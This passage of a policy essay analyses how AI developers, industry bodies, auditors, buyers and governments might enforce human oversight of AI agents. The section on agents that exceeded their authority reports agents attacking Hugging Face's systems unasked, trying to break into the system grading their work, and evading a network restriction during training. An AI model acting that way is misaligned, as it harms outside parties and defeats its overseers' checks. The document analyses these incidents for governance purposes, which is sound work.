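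Under an enforceable agreement, a firm that drops its human oversight checkpoints owes a penalty, which works like a regulator's fine. A firm that has made a conditional pledge can respond when it merely suspects a rival of dropping its checkpoints, but a court or arbitrator will want proof before enforcing the penalty.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

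A footnote in Anthropic's old pledge let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people still thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic's main reason for the change, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that one developer alone can't keep the overall risk low. If it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. In the two-firm game, Anthropic is refusing to earn 6 while its rival earns 13. The argument also assumes that Anthropic would use a lead better than its rivals would, which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

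Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the new version: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

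Version 3.0 replaces the pause with three promises that depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
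- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promise to match every competitor is unlikely to take effect. If each of five competitors has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all five do is only 33%. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

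Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals lacked them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This could become a problem if other developers copy the policy, because two firms that each promise to follow the other's improvements can both keep that promise without ever strengthening their safeguards.

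Anthropic's policy contains little about direct human supervision of agents. Once models can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by people or AI systems. It will also describe how it monitors its models in Risk Reports, published every three to six months. But the policy doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or list any actions that a person must approve. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which outsiders could check much more easily than the quality of an argument about risk.

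They disliked the new version at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because it keeps all existing safeguards and they prefer honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Honesty has value, but so does a pledge that a company might break, because breaking it would be much more embarrassing than publishing a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies releasing the model anyway.

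Anthropic says its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. However, a company gives up far less by publishing a policy than by pausing, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a more demanding commitment. Policies are also easy to change. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February. They may all have been improvements, but no competitor or regulator had to agree to them.

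### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they also tried to break into the system that graded their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

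METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending eight seconds on each would have needed about 156 hours to look through them, but the attack lasted only about three days.

Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training, and the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized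 scope in tests.

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up time and sales even when no law requires it. But each company was responding to problems with its own agents, which could hurt its business, so the pauses don't show that a developer would stop to prevent harm that fell mainly on outsiders. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

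Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. The essay links to the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which gives nobody the power to inspect a company. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to adopt embedded evaluators.

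On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The table compares the accord with the other steps.

| Step | What it requires on supervising agents | Who checks | Position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company pauses | Stopping risky training or tests until safeguards improve | The company | OpenAI resumed its largest run in August, then paused again in September |
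| Anthropic's evaluator commitment | Letting outsiders verify its safety practices and report incidents | METR | METR staff have worked inside Anthropic since October |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge | Similar access for outsiders | Evaluators chosen by OpenAI | Unclear whether anyone has comparable access |
| White House accord | Monitoring models and preventing unintended access to other systems | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee | Signed; Anthropic cites its work with METR |

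None of these steps requires a person to approve an agent's actions, but they could support human oversight by showing whether a company follows its own rules.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access to the company's internal systems on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

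Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so a strict evaluator may lose work to a more lenient one.

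In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. At three minutes per action, six people working full-time for a year could check about 216,000 agent actions, roughly a fifth of the number in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy.

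Krell's objection is strongest when nobody knows what kind of failure to look for. Checking a promise takes much less work, provided the promise is specific enough for violations to be counted. If a company skipped a required approval 2% of the time, a random sample of 200 complete and honest records would have a 98% chance of including at least one omission.

Evaluators also have to publish quickly. In the yearlong example, a rival that learned of a cut after three months would respond in time to make it unprofitable, but a rival that learned after six months would not. If companies cut their oversight just after a Risk Report, a conditional pledge could therefore work with reports every three months but fail with reports every six.

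The White House accord does less to make companies comparable. It establishes neither a common auditor nor a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies say they will meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could pass very different audits without either learning whether the other was as careful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

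A voluntary promise can have some legal force. American consumer law bans deceptive claims, so a company that advertises a safety practice it doesn't follow may face a lawsuit. It can usually avoid liability by withdrawing the promise before changing the practice.

According to Outlook India, Elon Musk suggested that companies could keep researching but withhold new capabilities from the public. Rivals could easily check whether a company had released a model. But withholding releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests.

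### When competitors may agree on safety

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

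The argument that competition erodes safety is a poor defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would do dangerously poor work. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would have to argue instead that their agreement improves competition, for example by giving buyers a safety label they can trust.

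Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that their agreement to share pollution-control technology had become a way to delay it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could similarly agree on a minimum level of oversight and quietly do no more than that.

AI developers face fairly low antitrust risk when they share methods for testing agents or publish an optional standard for checkpoints. The risk is lower still if they send sensitive information to an independent body instead of to each other. Agreeing not to release any model without outside review is riskier, and agreeing to limit how fast they improve their models could look like an illegal restriction on output. Agreeing on what to charge customers for human review would be price fixing.

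Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard is normally lawful if anyone can take part in setting it, the process is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to comply. A common minimum for human oversight fails the last condition because it has to be binding. That doesn't make it illegal, but regulators would examine its effects more closely.

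American companies have less guidance to rely on because the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but a favorable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. The president's signature on the accord doesn't protect the companies either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that approval by officials gives no immunity without a statute.

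Congress could protect agreements between AI developers from antitrust claims to different degrees. Under an existing law on joint research, courts must weigh an agreement's benefits, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages. In 2020 the government went further, using the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision and giving them a defense against antitrust claims.

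A similar exemption for AI safety could let developers agree on binding checkpoints, penalties and perhaps limits on pace. It would need to exclude agreements on prices and customers, and require a public record of what the companies agreed. The exemption would only remove a legal obstacle, so developers would still need a reason to sign and a way to check on each other, and those that didn't sign could undercut the rest. If Congress imposed the oversight duty itself, companies could comply without any agreement, and antitrust law already lets them lobby together for such a duty.

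### Speed and staying power

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should set standards together because passing laws takes time. METR's access began about a month after his essay, which supports his argument. The American train crew rule took far longer, and the EU's oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

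Voluntary agreements can also end quickly when the advantage from breaking them grows. Suppose rivals take three months to learn that a firm has dropped a checkpoint. Over a year, a conditional pledge then deters a firm that would earn 13 a month by dropping its checkpoint alone, but not one that would earn more than 16. A new model that makes unsupervised agents much more profitable could raise those earnings above 16 even if nobody's opinion of safety changed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before its models had clearly reached the levels at which keeping the pledge would have cost the most.

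Amodei believes competition can also strengthen safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in. He also objects that Anthropic is at the same time encouraging others to race toward more powerful AI, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate.

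Amodei no longer relies on voluntary action alone. The Decoder reports that he called in June for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. In his November essay, he outlines legislation that would also require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Lawmakers could start from METR's terms at Anthropic, which include what evaluators may see and who decides on redactions. Under a law, however, the developer could not cancel the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

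## Industry standards, auditors and self-regulatory organizations

An AI developer can end its arrangement with an outside evaluator, but an American brokerage firm that leaves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization that inspects it, must give up most of its business. Industries also police themselves in weaker ways.

| | Who writes the rule | Who must follow it | What happens on breach |
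| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical standard | A committee, mostly of industry experts | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Nothing by itself |
| Certificate | A standards body, whose rule a certifier applies | Firms that want the certificate | The firm loses the certificate |
| Independent audit | A legislature, a customer or the firm itself | The firm under audit | The auditor reports it, and someone else has to act |
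| Self-regulatory organization | The members, often subject to government approval | Every member, and in some industries every firm | A fine, suspension or expulsion |

A law can give a weaker instrument more force, as the AI Act will do for the European oversight standard prEN 18229-1 if the EU formally recognizes that standard.

### FINRA's power over stockbrokers

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, which has roughly 3,200 members. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar its employees from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects it and can overturn its penalties.

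FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, explains that Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. Firms must also name qualified supervisors and keep written evidence of transaction reviews. Supervisors generally may not report to, or have their pay set by, the people they supervise. A similar rule for AI agents might stop a firm from putting its reviewer under a manager who loses a bonus whenever the reviewer holds up a payment.

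FINRA has already punished a firm for nominal oversight of software. In 2021 it fined the broker Robinhood $57 million for several failures, including letting "bots" approve customers for options trading with little oversight from supervisors. The bots often approved customers based on contradictory information.

FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm. The study shows that compulsory membership and public records fail to keep many offenders out, but it doesn't show what would have happened without FINRA.

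Expulsion also has legal limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An American self-regulatory organization for AI agents would probably need similar government review, which would delay its most serious penalty.

FINRA has not told brokers when a person must approve an agent's action. Its report lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" as a risk, and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them. FINRA followed the report in January 2026 with a post about the agents its members use, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). The post, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes agents that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight,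 and states that it creates no new requirements.

The existing requirements still apply. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 oversight report signals a supervisory reckoning for autonomous AI* argues that a broker's duties change materially once a system can act instead of only writing text. Those duties include testing supervisory systems under Rule 3120. But brokers still have to guess how much review of a trading agent is enough to count as "reasonably designed". Financial Planning's *FINRA puts AI under microscope in latest regulatory oversight report* notes that the yearly report contains hints about enforcement priorities, so FINRA's first fine in this area may show brokers how much review it expects.

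### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and was never meant to replace the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, describes how INPO gets utilities to meet its standards. Ellis used to run INPO, so he is well informed but not neutral. All 26 nuclear utilities belonged to it. Its inspection teams include employees of other utilities, and they assess each plant against criteria that the industry helped write, which Ellis compares to an open-book quiz. INPO gives the plant a confidential numerical grade and briefs the utility's chief executive, who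 faces pressure from other chief executives to fix a poor result. A bad grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and despises the NRC, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, the plants in effect insure one another. That gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors.

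In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls this system communitarian regulation and considers it a surprising success. He drew on more than a hundred interviews and found that safety practices before Three Mile Island had been appalling. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needs the NRC. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect when, in 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the government had shown that it could cut off the owner's revenue.

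Ellis reports that American reactors delivered a median of about 91% of their possible output between 2007 and 2014, far more than before INPO. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no comparable group of plants stayed outside INPO, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Both the NRC's inspectors and INPO's teams also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

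Ellis doubts that other industries can easily copy INPO. Utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect from each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and closely guard the design of their products.

### A chemical industry program without sanctions

American chemical manufacturers created their own safety program, Responsible Care, a few years after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association made members promise to follow its codes, but for years it required no outside inspection and expelled nobody for breaking them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical firms did.

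The program may still have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who had found that members' pollution rose relative to that of similar nonmembers, later found fewer accidents at members' plants than at comparable plants. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbors. If so, a voluntary program for AI agents might persuade firms to protect their own databases but not their suppliers' payments.

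### When self-regulation is likely to work

INPO's members had a financial reason to police each other. Suppose a careless member has a 1% chance each month of an accident that costs every other member €500,000. The other 25 members each expect to lose €5,000 a month, or €125,000 in total, so they will gladly pay for inspectors. By contrast, when a bookkeeper's AI agent pays the wrong supplier, rival bookkeepers lose nothing and may gain clients.

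Expulsion deters cheating only if it costs a firm more than cheating earns. If a bookkeeping firm saves €3,000 a month by dropping its checkpoints and would lose €120,000 if its association expelled it, a monthly detection rate above 2.5% is enough to deter it. If its clients don't care whether it belongs, expulsion costs it nothing and won't deter it at any detection rate.

| Condition | Agent providers | Deployers |
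| --- | --- | --- |
| Few enough members to inspect | Yes for developers of leading models, but many more firms build agents on those models | No |
| One member's accident hurts the others | Partly, if it frightens customers or legislators | Rarely |
| Expulsion hurts | Only if laws or large customers require membership | Only if it costs them a license, customers or access to the agent |
| Inspectors can get incident data | Providers hold many logs, but may not see harm that happens elsewhere | Each firm knows about some of its own errors |
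| A government can step in | In some places, mainly for catastrophic risks | In regulated sectors such as finance |

The number of deployers is the hardest problem. A Stoneturn report on worker safety in the nuclear industry found that most of the country's 65 nuclear power sites had the equivalent of three or more full-time NRC inspectors. The general workplace safety agency had one inspector for about every 4,000 workplaces. If an inspector can visit 200 firms a year, visiting a million deployers every year would take 5,000 inspectors.

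A self-regulatory organization for agents would therefore do better to enroll providers and require them to build checkpoints into their products. It could visit a random sample of deployers to see how they use the checkpoints. Membership would have to be compulsory, because the only provider enforcing checkpoints would lose customers to one that let them switch the checkpoints off.

### What exists for agents

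The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative (2026) in February. NIST plans to produce voluntary guidelines, support industry-led standards, and research how other software can identify an agent and verify its permissions. It asked for comments on agents' security by March and on identity and authorization by April. This work could help an auditor determine which agent made a payment and for whom, but the announcement doesn't cover when a person should approve a payment.

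California has focused on the auditors. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". These organizations must have technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest, and refuse fees that depend on their findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them. Companies don't have to hire these organizations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The main benefit of an audit to a company is that if someone sues over harm from its AI, the court must treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

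A second California law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of AI controls required by state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a supporter compared such audits to those of financial statements. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. The Chamber has a point, since there is no agreed way to measure effective oversight comparable to the detailed rules accountants use to measure profit.

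Illinois went further by making audits compulsory in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028 each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents its oversight. Every year an independent auditor must examine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including its requirement that developers follow their own plans. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

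Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so it does not address a clerk who approves payments without reviewing them.

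In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators but could choose which. A regulator that found a cheaper way to achieve the same safety would win customers. By contrast, companies can decline to hire any of California's approved auditors.

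Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. A government can prevent this when errors are frequent. Suppose it allows 10 misdirected payments per million, and one regulator's clients make 5 million payments a year. The limit would be 50 errors, and officials would easily notice 100. But if lax supervision leads to one disaster every ten years, the government may learn of the problem only after the disaster. For rare harms, it would also have to inspect the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

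### A sample rule for the invoice agent

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) collected ten principles for managing agents from developers, researchers and governments. They include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and interruptibility. Those are sensible principles, but they don't tell the kitchen distributor which of its 400 weekly payments need a clerk's approval. A minimum rule for invoice agents might say:

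1. The bank connection releases a payment without human approval only if the supplier's account has been on file for 30 days, the invoice matches an unpaid order to within 2%, and that week's payments to the supplier total less than €2,000.
2. The agent may not delete or reject an invoice without approval.
3. The reviewer sees the invoice, the order and any recent change of bank details. She can refuse, and the firm schedules at least three minutes for each decision.
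4. The provider's software adds about one faulty payment a week to those awaiting approval, and cancels it if she approves it. If she catches fewer than 25 of 50 in a year, the firm must change how it reviews payments.
5. A named person can stop the agent at any time.
6. The firm keeps a record of each request, approval and result for a year, and reports wrong payments that harm outsiders.

If 60 actions a week need approval, the clerk spends three hours on them instead of the 20 hours needed to review all 400 payments. The pass mark in the fourth rule allows for luck. A clerk who catches 60% of errors on average would pass about 94% of the time, while one who catches 40% would pass about 10%.

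The sixth rule follows advice from AAIF, an industry foundation that works on open standards for agents. AAIF recommends recording what the agent requested, what happened, and which versions of the model and policy were in use. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues suggest testing agents under realistic and adversarial conditions, including checking whether they wait for approval. An auditor could run the following tests in a day.

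| Requirement | What the auditor does |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can bypass a checkpoint | Tries to release a test payment without approval, then compares the bank statement with the approvals |
| Limits catch divided payments | Submits a €6,000 invoice as four invoices of €1,500 |
| The clerk has time | Compares her scheduled hours with the number of decisions |
| The clerk pays attention | Recalculates her catch rate from the provider's records |
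| Someone can stop the agent | Asks the named person, without warning, to stop it during a test batch |
| The agent doesn't lose invoices | Asks 20 suppliers which of their invoices are unpaid |

The bank statement and the suppliers' answers are especially useful because the distributor can't edit them. The clerk's reviews cost €3,750 at €25 an hour, and the yearly audit would add about a fifth to that if the auditor charged €800.

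The rule would work less well for very small businesses. If a café owner approves two payments a week, one planted error a week would make up a third of the payments she reviews, and she would soon learn to expect it. The provider could plant errors less often and combine the results from hundreds of small customers. The combined results would show whether its approval screen helps people notice mistakes, but not whether any one owner is paying attention.

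### Capture and box-ticking

An industry that writes its own rules may write them to suit itself. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modeled partly on INPO. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* recounts that the commission wanted this body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which published some 500 industry standards but also lobbied against tougher safety rules. In 2011, API set up a safety center within its own organization.

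INPO also depends on its members' dues, yet the utilities put up with harsh inspections because they feared each other's accidents. Bookkeepers have little fear of each other's mistakes, so a self-regulatory organization for invoice agents would be easier to capture. Giving suppliers seats on its board and requiring a government to approve its rules would help. California's law requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the state agency makes the final decisions.

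Who chooses and pays an auditor can also affect how accurately it reports. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed how factories obtained pollution audits. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result, but it still lets developers choose and pay their auditors.

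Critics of the Illinois bill also objected to its auditing provisions. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports a state senator's complaint that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. Legislators then clarified who qualifies, but the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". A vague plan, such as a promise to review important actions "as appropriate", makes this problem worse and reduces the audit to a formality.

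Precise rules can also lead to box-ticking. The distributor could schedule three minutes for each decision but have the clerk answer the phone during that time. Planted errors would expose this, unless the firm trained her to spot the kinds of error the software usually plants. The provider would therefore have to keep changing the planted errors, and the wrong payments that firms report under the sixth rule would be a good source of new ones.

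## Procurement terms, insurance and liability

A large customer can impose a rule like the one for invoice agents, without waiting for a legislature or an industry body, by refusing to buy any agent that doesn't meet it. An insurer can do much the same by refusing cover. Liability instead lets the firm choose its own oversight but makes it pay for the harm its agent causes.

### How one buyer can set a floor

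Suppose a provider sells an invoice agent to 1,000 customers, 100 of them government agencies, and earns €2,000 a year from each. The government announces that it will only buy an agent that cannot release a payment without a person's approval and that shows the reviewer the order beside the invoice. These features would cost the provider €150,000 a year. The provider agrees to add them because the agencies' business is worth €200,000 a year. If only 50 of the customers were agencies, their business would be worth €100,000 a year, and the government would have to pay at least €50,000 more a year to get the same features.

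The provider then has to decide what to sell its other 900 customers. Maintaining the old version for them costs, say, €90,000 a year. If 3% of them would leave because of the new checkpoints, moving everyone to the new version loses only €54,000, so the provider does that, and the government's condition becomes a minimum for firms that never asked for it. If more than 5% would leave, the provider keeps both versions.

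A software provider can maintain a separate version for the government at very little cost, because a checkpoint may be a setting that it turns off for all other customers. The approval screen is more likely to reach those customers, since the provider has already built it and few of them would object to it. Each customer employs its own clerks, so the reviewer's time does not carry over from the government to other customers.

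Suppliers make separate versions of their models for governments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic offers national security agencies. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use, but Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

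A purchasing condition also fails if the buyer doesn't check that it is met. This is a particular problem for public agencies, because they deploy the systems they buy. An agency can require a well-designed approval screen and then give its own clerk eight seconds to review each payment, and the supplier has no reason to object.

### American and European rules for public buyers

In April 2025, OMB, the White House's budget office, issued memos on how federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before deployment, training for the people who oversee the system, and human oversight suited to the use. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it.

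An agency can't avoid these duties just by adding a human reviewer, because OMB's definition can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision. This improves on California's automated-decision rules. But an agency can still argue, as employers can under SB 947, that the AI's output was only one factor among several. OMB also exempts intelligence agencies and small, temporary pilots, and M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems.

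Agencies had a year to document that they follow the practices. They must be ready to report to OMB and publish an inventory of their AI uses, but nobody can tell from these records whether staff rush through their reviews. OMB also requires an independent review before an official accepts the risk of a high-impact use, but that review happens before anyone has seen how staff behave in daily work.

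The memos may still influence what companies build. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the federal position is a guidepost and that companies will have to adapt their products to it. That prediction is more plausible for test reports than for checkpoints. OMB's advice on contracts is also mild. M-25-21 encourages agencies to monitor a product after buying it "where appropriate", which a hurried contracting officer could easily read as permission not to monitor it at all.

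The EU's model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are optional and come in two versions, one for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version turns the AI Act's main requirements, including human oversight, into contractual obligations that the supplier owes the public buyer. A city buying a recruitment agent could therefore require a working stop button before the Act's own requirement takes effect. The clauses don't cover payment or liability, so the city would have to set a penalty for a missing stop button elsewhere in the contract.

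### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Some buyers want fewer restrictions than the supplier does. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's approval.

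That fall the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Like a procurement floor, this term sets one condition for all suppliers, but it forbids suppliers' limits instead of requiring them.

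Anthropic argued that its own testing showed Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that surveillance law was written before AI had its current capabilities. The department replied that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military operates within the law. Emil Michael, a senior department official, also claimed that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. The department's argument about democratic control is serious because voters can't remove a supplier. But the department's own officials write much of the policy on how much human control a weapon needs, so what counts as lawful can change.

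On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that he "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised these concerns. Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

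| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A 2010 defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic might restrict Claude's military use |

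The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic also could not see whether the department obeyed its restrictions. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company about contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

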